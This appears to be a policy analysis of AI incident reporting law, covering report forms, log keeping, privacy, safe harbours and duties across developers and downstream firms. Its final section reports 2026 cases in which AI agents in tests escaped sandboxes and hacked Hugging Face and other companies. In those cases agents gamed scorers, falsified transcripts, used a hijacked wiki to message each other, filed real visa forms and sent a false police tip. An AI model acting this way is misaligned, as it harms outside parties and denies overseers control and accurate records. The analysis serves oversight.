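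GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, proposes changes to the law. California officials said the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

The brief recommends that lawmakers make near misses reportable, cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. It also recommends that they specify which data developers must preserve, require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents, try out safe harbours for early and candid reports, and check that developers fix failures and share the lessons. These proposals mainly concern frontier developers, so a hospital's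 near misses would need a separate rule, though much of the list would suit that rule too.

### Three forms and who could fill them in

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), the draft form for high-risk systems, resembles a form for reporting a faulty appliance. It has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, but none for the foundation model, the prompts or the logs. The field labelled "Model", beside the catalogue number, evidently refers to the product's model. The software firm could mention or omit its foundation model in the free-text description.

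Another field records the estimated number of users affected. The user of the triage assistant is the nurse, so a literal count would leave out the man who had the cardiac arrest.

The OECD's form is for anyone who wants to report an incident. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its monitor of AI news, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the 29 that appeared in at least three sources or added essential details, and seven of these are mandatory. This method favours information that is already easy to find, because the news monitor and the AI Incident Database rely largely on news stories, which rarely mention a system prompt.

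Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, propose standard components for compulsory reports that could also guide voluntary and citizen reports. Sidhu and colleagues compared CSET's approach with two others, including the OECD's, and found that CSET's had the most detailed technical documentation, including model cards, which summarise a model's design and test results. The OECD put more weight on how people use a system and how independently it acts.

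The next table combines the main fields for the triage case. It also includes two items from the Commission's separate form for models with systemic risk, which act legal describes. The table assumes that the model developer hosts the model.

| Field | Form | Hospital | Software firm | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the event and its discovery | All three | Yes | Time of the rating only | Time of the request only |
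| Type and severity of harm | All three | Yes | No | No |
| People affected | All three | Its own patients | Number of ratings at all hospitals | No |
| Product version and EU registration number | Commission | Perhaps, from the screen or contract | Yes | No |
| Use and degree of autonomy | OECD | Local practice | Intended design | No |
| Model documentation | CSET | No | Only what the developer supplied | Yes |
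| Likely cause | All three | Staffing, training or record system | Prompt or scaffolding | Model |
| Corrective action | Commission | On its own wards | In the product | In the model |
| Foundation model involved | Commission's systemic-risk form | Probably not | Yes | Yes, once it knows of the case |
| Inputs and outputs behind the failure | Commission's systemic-risk form | What the nurse typed and saw | Full prompt and reply | Full prompt and reply, if kept |

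No firm can complete the form alone. The hospital knows that the man collapsed but probably cannot name the foundation model. The software firm has the prompt but doesn't know whether he survived. The model developer may have processed the request but cannot find it among millions unless someone sends the time or a request number.

Each of the three firms could instead fill in its own part of one report. The form should let them answer "unknown", since a guess about the cause may be hard to withdraw later. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing scheme that marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels would work for causes. The hospital could then file on the first day without waiting for the software firm to examine its code.

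### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

A report can describe the cause of an incident only if somebody kept the evidence. A log that contains only the word "routine" is consistent with many explanations. The table lists the records that would help an investigator choose between them.

| Record | Question it would answer | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Did the host change the model before the rating? | The host uses the same name for successive versions |
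| Prompts | Did the words "chest pain" reach the model? | The software firm deletes conversations to protect privacy |
| Tool calls and results | Did the man's cardiac history arrive? | The log keeps the request but not the result |
| Permissions | Could the assistant open his cardiology notes? | The hospital stores only its current settings |
| Human approvals | Did the nurse have the time and information to disagree? | The log records a click but not what was on the screen |

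SAFE's draft has a similar list for agents, according to Axios: prompts, traces of the agent's actions, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the harness, the software that surrounds an agent and has access to everything it does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. In the triage case, the harness is the software firm's scaffolding, so the firm under investigation would control the records and could alter them.

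As a safeguard, the firm could send the hospital a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes the file afterwards. The hospital could then check whether the log had been altered without holding a copy of other hospitals' data. The fingerprint would not reveal events that the firm had never logged.

GovAI's recommendation on agent attribution matters most when an agent acts outside the organisation that runs it. Suppose a hospital's agent books scans at a private clinic and mistakenly cancels another patient's appointment. The clinic may see only a login from an ordinary staff account. If the agent had its own identity, linked to a named operator, the clinic would know whom to contact and the hospital would know which log to preserve. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agent memory systems may not support such an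 investigation, and tracing becomes harder when several agents pass work to each other.

A hospital could store fewer records by keeping all ratings for a fixed period and automatically extending that period for patients who later need intensive care. It would have to tell the software firm which records to keep longer, but it could identify them by request number instead of name.

### Patients' privacy and firms' secrets

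The records that explain the rating contain the man's medical history and the software firm's system prompt, which a competitor might want to copy. Removing his name gives limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. In a small town, the man's age and the hour of his cardiac arrest might be enough to identify him.

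The best protection is to send the authority only a short report and a case number at first. The authority can demand the prompt and the chart if it investigates, provided it can also order the firms to preserve them.

A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would create a federal reporting hub, probably run by NIST, that keeps reports confidential and lets only government agencies see sensitive specifications. This would protect the software firm's trade secrets from competitors. It could also prevent the hospital from learning whether the prompt was at fault, so the agency would have to tell the hospital at least what to stop doing. Gailmard and colleagues count trade secrecy among the reasons regulators know much less than AI companies. Letting a firm withhold its prompt even from the regulator would widen that gap.

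Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that others can review. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers of publication, but it would not alone decide what to publish. For the triage assistant, a notice might warn all hospitals that ratings are unreliable when the record system times out, without identifying the hospital or patient or revealing the wording of the prompt.

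Security flaws need more caution. Wei and Heim point out that sharing details of a vulnerability carries risks, while sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. A notice about the timeout would help other hospitals and be of little use to an attacker, but one explaining how to make the assistant reveal patients' files should probably wait until the firm has fixed the flaw.

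### One fault, 28 reports

Suppose a new version of a foundation model handles chest pain badly, and two products use it: the triage assistant and a rival firm's symptom checker. In one month, the fault contributes to 12 injuries, seven with the assistant and five with the symptom checker. The hospital and the software firm each file a report for every injury, for a total of 24. Three nurses also write to an independent body. The model developer files one report covering all 12 injuries. The EU's Code of Practice allows this if the report meets the deadline for the earliest incident.

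| What an analyst counts | Number | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 + 12 + 3 + 1 = 28 | Nothing |
| Injuries | 12 | One incident number for everyone who reports the same case |
| Products involved | 2 | A product and version number |
| Underlying faults | 1 | A version number for the foundation model, and an investigation |

An analyst might count 28 incidents if the reports lacked shared identifiers, or a single incident after seeing only the developer's report. Twelve is the right measure of harm, but whoever decides what to repair needs to know that there is one fault. If the reports named only the products, each software firm might spend weeks looking for a mistake in its own prompt.

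The Commission's draft form already has fields for two of these identifiers, the authority's reference number and the product's registration in the EU database. The authority could issue the reference number when the hospital first gives notice. The hospital would pass it to the software firm, which would pass it to the model developer, and all three would put it on their reports. Authorities in different countries would have to use a single series of numbers or link their numbers in a common register. The nurses' reports are harder to match if they are anonymous, but the date and product would narrow the search.

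The form still needs a field for the foundation model and its exact version, and the host would have to change the version number whenever it changed the model. Otherwise the reports could link all 12 injuries to a model name without showing that the injuries began after an update.

A popular model will appear in many reports by chance, so a shared version number does not prove a shared fault. If 80% of all ratings came from products using this version, and the model had nothing to do with the injuries, the chance that all 12 cases would involve it would be 0.8^12, or about 7%. At 20%, the chance would be about 4 in a billion. The analyst therefore needs the hosts' usage figures as well as the reports, and the software firms would still have to rerun the 12 cases on the old and new versions.

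## Can downstream firms bear these duties, and how would other firms respond?

A law can require logs, reports and investigations from the software firm and the hospital, but a small firm may struggle to afford them. The model developer may take less care once another firm is responsible for safety. A firm that fears a lawsuit may report as little as it can.

### Three ways to handle modified models

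Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to the risks of modified models. A regulator could place duties directly on the firms that modify models, make model developers manage what their customers do, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm.

The best argument for direct duties is that the regulator can act against the firm that made the dangerous change. Otherwise it may have to rely on the model developer to cut that firm off. Well-meaning builders would also know what the law requires of them, and even a light duty such as registration would let the regulator identify builders. The main drawback is that the firms are numerous and varied. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check. A builder that reaches the model only through an interface might also be unable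 to tell whether it had damaged a safeguard.

The second approach relies on companies that have more money and expertise, and several of them already do part of what it would require. A developer could test in advance which modifications would make its model dangerous, vet its customers, and withdraw access from any customer that trains the model on chemical weapons data. The regulator would need to supervise only a few large companies. But these controls mostly fail once people can download the model's weights. A developer that is responsible for what its customers do might also ban harmless modifications or store chat logs for long periods.

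An advantage of tort law is that a court can hold a firm responsible for a kind of failure that no regulator predicted. A firm that harms nobody pays no damages. Governments can also issue guidance without legislation, and this may influence what courts regard as reasonable care.

However, the man with chest pain would have to prove that a firm was careless and that this delayed his treatment, while the firms hold the logs. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports that a proposed EU directive on AI liability would have made such claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive also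 covers makers of defective components, which might include the model developer.

Williams and colleagues would combine these approaches in stages, with duties on builders last. Initial guidance would advise builders to choose models whose developers accept incident reports, and to report incidents promptly. Rules would require model developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. Governments would also investigate whether modified models had caused known harms before deciding on duties for builders.

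The last step in this sequence depends on evidence that the first step asks but does not require firms to supply. If the software firm keeps no record of its model version, an investigator may be unable to show that a modification caused harm, and the lack of proof then counts against regulation. A basic duty to keep version records and report serious injuries should therefore come before any decision on heavier duties, such as safety cases.

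### The cost for a small firm

Williams and colleagues discuss the burden on small firms only in general terms, but CISA has estimated the cost of a comparable duty, reporting cyber incidents under CIRCIA. Its 2024 proposal put the cost to industry at about $1.4 billion over 11 years. For roughly 316,000 entities, that averages about $4,400 each, or $400 a year. The average is low partly because few entities would have an incident to report in any given year. It is a poor guide to the cost for very small companies because the proposed rule excludes most of them.

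Much of the cost is fixed, so it is a greater burden for small firms. Suppose the software firm needs 100 hours a year to maintain its logs, arrange on-call cover and rehearse its response to an incident. That is more than 1% of the working time of five employees, but about 0.01% for a company with 500.

Some existing laws relieve small firms of routine paperwork but still require them to report serious events. US workplace safety rules exempt employers with ten or fewer employees from keeping routine injury records, but these employers must still report a worker's death within eight hours. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets microenterprises simplify their quality management systems, but under Article 63 they must still monitor their products and report serious incidents. Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower.

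On the same principle, an AI law could excuse a five-person software firm from periodic summaries and a detailed monitoring plan, but still make it report deaths and serious injuries. The law should not excuse the firm from logging, which is fairly cheap once the code exists.

### How a duty on builders can make developers less careful

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model how a safety rule for one firm changes what another firm does. Their players are a regulator, the developer of a general-purpose model, and a builder that adapts the model for a particular field. They move in this order:

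1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the builder or both.
2. The developer and the builder agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level *a*, or withdraws.
4. The builder brings the finished product to safety level *b*, or withdraws.

If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue is *r* × *b*, because customers pay more for a safer product. The developer receives a share *d* of the revenue, and the builder receives the rest. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its effort, so every further improvement costs more than the last:

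- Developer's profit = *d* × *r* × *b* − *c*₀ × *a*²
- Builder's profit = (1 − *d*) × *r* × *b* − *c*₁ × (*b* − *a*)²

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm earns 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds. Adding more than 0.25 units isn't worthwhile, so each firm stops there and the finished product has 0.5 units of safety.

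Now the regulator requires a final level of 0.4 from the builder alone. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer now knows that the builder must reach 0.4 even if the developer does nothing. By doing nothing, the developer earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, compared with 0.1875 before the rule. The builder stays in the market because it still makes a small profit, and the product ends up less safe than without the rule.

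| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Builder 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Builder 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Builder 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer 0.25, builder 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Developer 0.5, builder 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

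Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum below the unregulated level will reduce safety whenever the firms share revenue and have costs of this form. In the example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 does so. If the developer's share were only a fifth, the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.5. The loss can be tiny, as in the paper's own worked example, where the firms change the revenue split in response to the rule and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

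A minimum level of effort for the developer prevents the problem if it is at least as high as the developer would have chosen anyway and both firms stay in the market. Setting both firms' minimums slightly above their voluntary levels makes the product safer and both firms more profitable. The firms could not rely on a promise to do this, because the builder would save money by cutting its effort after the developer had paid for its own. A regulator would find these minimums hard to set because it cannot observe what the firms would have done without the rule.

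Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer and several competing builders and finds instead that a minimum for builders never reduces the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's cost function and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too. Tsoy's developer invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it can charge builders for part of the safety work it saves them. In the earlier model, the firms fix the split before the developer invests, so the developer gains nothing by saving the builder work. Even in Tsoy's model, strict rules may slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

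Neither paper tests its model on real firms, and Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Both models also assume that either firm can supply safety. Either firm may be able to improve the triage assistant's judgement about chest pain with more training, but only the software firm can correct code that opens the wrong patient's file.

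### Does a duty to report have the same effect?

A duty to report sets no minimum level of safety, so it does not assure the developer that the builder will make up for the developer's neglect. Suppose the builder must report every serious injury and loses customers each time. In Laufer and colleagues' model, this would work like an extra reward for safety, so the builder would add more than 0.25. The developer would still choose 0.25, because the builder would add the same amount whatever the developer chose, and the product would become safer. The developer could again have reason to neglect safety if the authority responded to the reports by setting a low minimum for the builder alone.

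Reports can also put pressure on the developer, especially if they identify the model. Ben Colman of the deepfake detection company Reality Defender argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that suppliers have a stronger incentive to fix problems early if they know their customers will disclose them.

Burnat and Davidson analyse a similar effect in a model of an AI vendor and a customer that would find it costly to switch vendors. The vendor decides how much to spend on reducing harm, and its expected penalty depends partly on how much evidence reaches the regulator. In their example, the probability of harm is 37% without a reporting duty. Suppose a duty adds a penalty of 0.2 on the model's scale, multiplied by the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form. If that share is half, the probability of harm falls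 to 28%. If it is only 1%, as it was for medical device problems in the US before hospitals had to report them, the probability stays at about 37%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a duty that firms mostly ignore would hardly change the vendor's behaviour.

A reporting duty can also discourage firms from looking for problems. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that choose how much to learn about the dangers of their products. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms already know. But firms investigate more when they can withhold bad results, so voluntary disclosure is sometimes better for society. This holds if firms are not liable for harm, or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm even if it was careful, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have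 the same effect.

A hospital could respond to a reporting duty by cancelling the chart reviews that reveal wrong ratings. To prevent that, the law could require a set number of random reviews each year.

### Why firms stay silent

The most obvious reason not to report is that a report may become evidence in a lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and suppress technical findings that could be evidence of negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance, and the paper predicts the same for AI.

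A report can also damage the hospital's relationship with its supplier. If the hospital has built its records and training around the assistant, it cannot easily leave, and accusing the software firm may only slow its support. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers with high switching costs monitor less because they can do little with what they learn. Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 on the model's scale lowers the probability of harm from 37% to 27%. A right to take logs, prompts and test cases to another supplier might therefore make hospitals more willing to look for faults.

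Reporting can also invite enforcement against the reporter. An inspector who comes to examine the assistant may discover that the hospital let untrained staff use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that current liability rules expose the person who approves the last step, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. The nurse may be the first to notice a wrong rating, but if she accepted it, she has good reason not to report it.

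Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to litigation, which would make a reporting law hard to pass. He also expects sweeping requirements to burden firms and collect unnecessary information, and would focus instead on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, thinks a well-designed system reduces the legal risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring, learned from reported incidents and made improvements has documents to show in court that it acted reasonably.

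Which of them is right depends largely on what the company does after reporting. If the software firm reports a fault in March and repairs it in April, its records will probably help it in court. If it leaves the fault alone and another patient is injured in July, the March report will show that it knew. Some legal risk is therefore useful because it gives firms a reason to repair the faults they report. Thierer and Jeanmarie are closer on scope. Jeanmarie would require reports only of high-consequence events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and leave near-miss reports voluntary.

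### What a safe harbour should exclude

NASA's reporting system protects pilots who report their own mistakes, partly because NASA has no power to punish them. It keeps their names confidential but opens its database and safety bulletins to every pilot. Pilots who report promptly get limited immunity, but only for inadvertent violations, as Accascina notes in CircleID. US aviation regulations also exclude accidents and criminal offences, so the protection mainly covers near misses and minor errors. An AI scheme with the same limits would protect a nurse who reported a wrong rating that she had caught in time, but might not cover a report of the man's cardiac arrest.

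Compulsory duties can also come with protection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details, and requires a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence. The paper suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026) emphasises that aviation also separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

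Immunity may be less attractive to AI companies than to pilots. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft does without a report from the pilot. A pilot who stays silent may still face punishment, which makes immunity valuable. An AI company may be the only one that knows of a failure on its own servers, so silence could protect it better than any safe harbour. An AI scheme would need random audits and penalties for concealment to change that.

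*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for firms that disclose near misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a more demanding bargain. A firm that discovers a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a lower penalty or immunity, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. For the triage assistant, a safe harbour should not cover:

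- deliberate or reckless conduct, such as selling the assistant after tests showed that it missed heart attacks;
- altered logs, or reports that omit facts the firm knew;
- reports that a firm files only after a journalist or regulator has found the problem;
- a repeat of the same fault after the firm has had time to repair it;
- an injured patient's claim for compensation.

The exclusion for compensation matters because immunity from a civil claim would come at the patient's expense, not the state's. The law could still bar claimants from using the report itself as evidence, provided they could obtain the underlying logs and charts. An honest firm would then have less to fear from reporting, and patients would still have the evidence they need.

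### Reporting duties in contracts

A model developer could require incident reports from its customers without waiting for legislation. It could make reporting a condition of access and require the software firm to put the same term in its contract with the hospital. Such a contract can specify where to send reports, the deadline and the request number to quote, and it can bind customers in countries that have no AI law. Williams and colleagues would advise developers to encourage these reports, and they discuss requiring developers to list forbidden modifications in their licences and enforce those bans.

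This works only if the developer wants the information. A developer that would rather not learn of a defect can leave out the clause or never enforce it. Its strongest sanction is to cut off the customer, which would cost the developer revenue and could disable a product that hospitals depend on. If anyone can download the weights, the developer may not know who should be reporting.

A contract also does not ensure that the authority or other hospitals learn anything. The developer could keep every report secret, and a confidentiality clause could discourage the hospital from sharing what it knows. Legislation would have to override such clauses, at least for reports to the authority.

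Contracts can move the cost of a failure from one firm to another. Williams and colleagues note that the terms of service could indemnify either the developer or the builder. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that contracts allocate losses between providers and deployers without providing for the person harmed. It also warns that a party that bears no losses will invest too little in preventing them. An indemnity that made the builder pay for every failure could therefore make the developer less careful, even without a badly designed safety rule.

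*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that liability for each layer of a system can fall on whoever controls that layer, and that naming a downstream firm as the system's owner does not alone make it responsible for layers it cannot control. A law could limit indemnities on the same basis. The software firm could agree to pay for faults in its own prompt and scaffolding, but the developer could not make it pay for faults in the model's training.

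## Which incidents escape any division of duties by role?

Making each firm responsible for the layer it controls works when the layers belong to different, identifiable firms. In several of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, one company trained the model, ran it and kept the logs, and the people affected had never chosen to deal with the company. In other cases, nobody can tell who ran the model, or several firms' systems cause harm together although each works as designed. A firm can also hold several roles at once or move from one to another.

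### A test that reached another company

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part.

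The models ran as many separate agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were mainly looking for a way to get a passing score without solving them.

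| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did | What Hugging Face knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing yet |
| 5 July | Opens a security incident after an outage; those in charge do not grasp what the messages mean | Nothing yet |
| 8 July | Resumes the tests | Nothing yet |
| 11–16 July | Does not notice the attack | Agents break in; Hugging Face detects them and discloses the attack on the 16th |
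| 19 July | An alert leads to an investigation, and OpenAI begins to stop the tests | Still does not know whose model it was |
| 20–21 July | Makes the connection, informs Hugging Face and publishes its role | Learns the source |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed the harm first but could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the tests. The agents kept working inside OpenAI's network for three days after Hugging Face's public notice. If an authority had asked every company running hacking tests that week whether the agents were theirs, OpenAI might have found out sooner.

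There is less evidence about who knew what inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked on its premises for six days, without payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. But they concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation or response, so the account of the warning in May is the company's own. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, always on a small scale.

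### Different answers in Brussels and California

OpenAI told the European Commission about the incident before it told the public. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters, describes this as a voluntary briefing.

Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report is less certain. Bastians and Herbosch argue in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it plausibly did, but their argument needs several steps. The incident doesn't fit the Act's definition of a serious incident well, because the agents injured nobody and damaged no physical property. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

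The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. Bastians and Herbosch therefore base their argument on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's involvement can be indirect, and once Sol's involvement brings the incident under the Act, a useful report has to describe the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

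The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) finds it unclear how this exemption applies when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can already apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once someone in the EU uses its output.

The AI Office judged the briefing insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

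In California, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar view in July. Three of the four kinds of event in SB 53 require harm that the attack did not cause. The fourth, deception of the developer, has three elements:

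- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unproven. The falsified transcripts, which became public a month later, make it more likely, although the agents' recorded reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people.
- **The test was not designed to elicit the deception.** This is arguably true, since ExploitGym measures hacking skill in a closed environment.
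- **The event showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to establish, because the attack caused little financial loss and no injuries.

A developer can seldom judge the last element before investigating, yet the report is supposed to start the investigation. New York and Illinois use the same definition. LawAI, a legal think tank, points out that it is also uncertain whether the internal model took enough computing power to train to count as a frontier model.

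The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar gap. It would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's draft was three days old when Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### Actions that nobody noticed for weeks

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

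In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The police had little reason to suspect that an AI company's test had produced it. Anthropic had the transcript but did not find the problem until late September, and it told the police in early October. A duty to report promptly after discovery would have shortened the delay by only a few days, whereas earlier detection could have shortened it by two months.

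Sometimes outsiders find the evidence first. Researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to message one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had detected the activity. OpenAI later sent the Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when.

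Counting these companies as deployers as well as developers would not have closed the gap in the EU, because deployers' reporting duties there cover only high-risk systems, and a hacking benchmark is not one. In October, US federal agencies published guidance on what they call a "super intelligence control incident". Hoefer says the term covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside the company. The visa applications would probably qualify, but the guidance is voluntary.

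### When nobody knows who ran the model

If the agents at Hugging Face had used an open-weight model on rented servers, Hugging Face would have had the same records of the attack and the same uncertainty about its source. But no developer would have recognised its own test and come forward five days later. At best, an investigator might have identified the model, and even then its developer would have had no logs and no way to stop the copies.

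The EU's duties are also lightest here. Only providers of models with systemic risk must monitor them after release and report incidents, according to CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025). Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk have only copyright duties and a duty to summarise the training data (Uuk, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, 2026). Even the developer of an open model with systemic risk cannot report incidents it never hears about.

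Many open-weight deployments have a known operator. A hospital that runs a triage assistant on its own machines, for example, can keep the logs and report injuries. Cases are more difficult when the operator hides or does not know that anything is wrong. An appointment agent left running on a server might book and cancel slots at a clinic for months. The clinic would see the missed appointments, but the only person who could switch the agent off would have forgotten about it.

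### Harm from several systems at once

The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes that one system causes an incident and a single occurrence sets it off, according to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026). Its examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without agreement between sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and reduced the value of shares by almost a trillion dollars within minutes.

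The triage assistant could become part of such a loop. Suppose it factors in the number of free beds when it rates borderline patients, and another supplier's bed-planning agent uses those ratings to decide how many beds to staff. On a busy night, the assistant rates a few borderline patients as less urgent because beds are short. The agent receives fewer urgent ratings and closes more beds, so the assistant lowers more ratings. Each supplier's logs would show its product responding correctly to its inputs, and only the hospital could compare the two sets of logs.

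The draft guidance handles that case better than the critique suggests. It counts indirect causes, and its test is whether the harm would probably have occurred anyway. The patient would probably have had a bed if either the assistant's ratings had not fallen or the agent had not closed beds. Both suppliers therefore contributed, and both should report if both products are high-risk systems.

The test fails when many systems are involved and no single one is necessary for the outcome. If 30 fuel sellers use similar algorithms and prices would have risen with any 29 of them, each seller can truthfully say that its own algorithm made no difference. Better guidance would not cover this, because fuel pricing and share trading are not among the Act's high-risk uses, and guidance cannot add to the list.

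The Hugging Face attack also came from many agents working together, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things no agent could have managed alone. But one company ran all the agents and held their transcripts. When the agents belong to different firms, an investigator first has to find out which firms were involved.

### Firms with several roles, and roles that change

Anthropic's earlier disclosure, in July 2026, shows how two firms that share a task can leave a gap between them. Several Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. The same partner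 had built the tests behind all four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The partner designed the environment where the model ran but did not train the model or build a product for customers, so it does not fit any of the usual roles. In a similar case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, until The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The laboratory probably had the earliest evidence, but the state laws would not cover it unless it trained its own frontier models.

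GPT-5.6 Sol's legal position changed during an incident. OpenAI was testing the model on 8 July, released it on 9 July, and later found that it had taken part in an attack that began around 11 July. Bastians and Herbosch call whether Sol was on the market before the incident a rather technical question. They add that the answer matters less than it seems, because some authors interpret the rules as requiring a model intended for the EU market to comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement cannot begin until its release.

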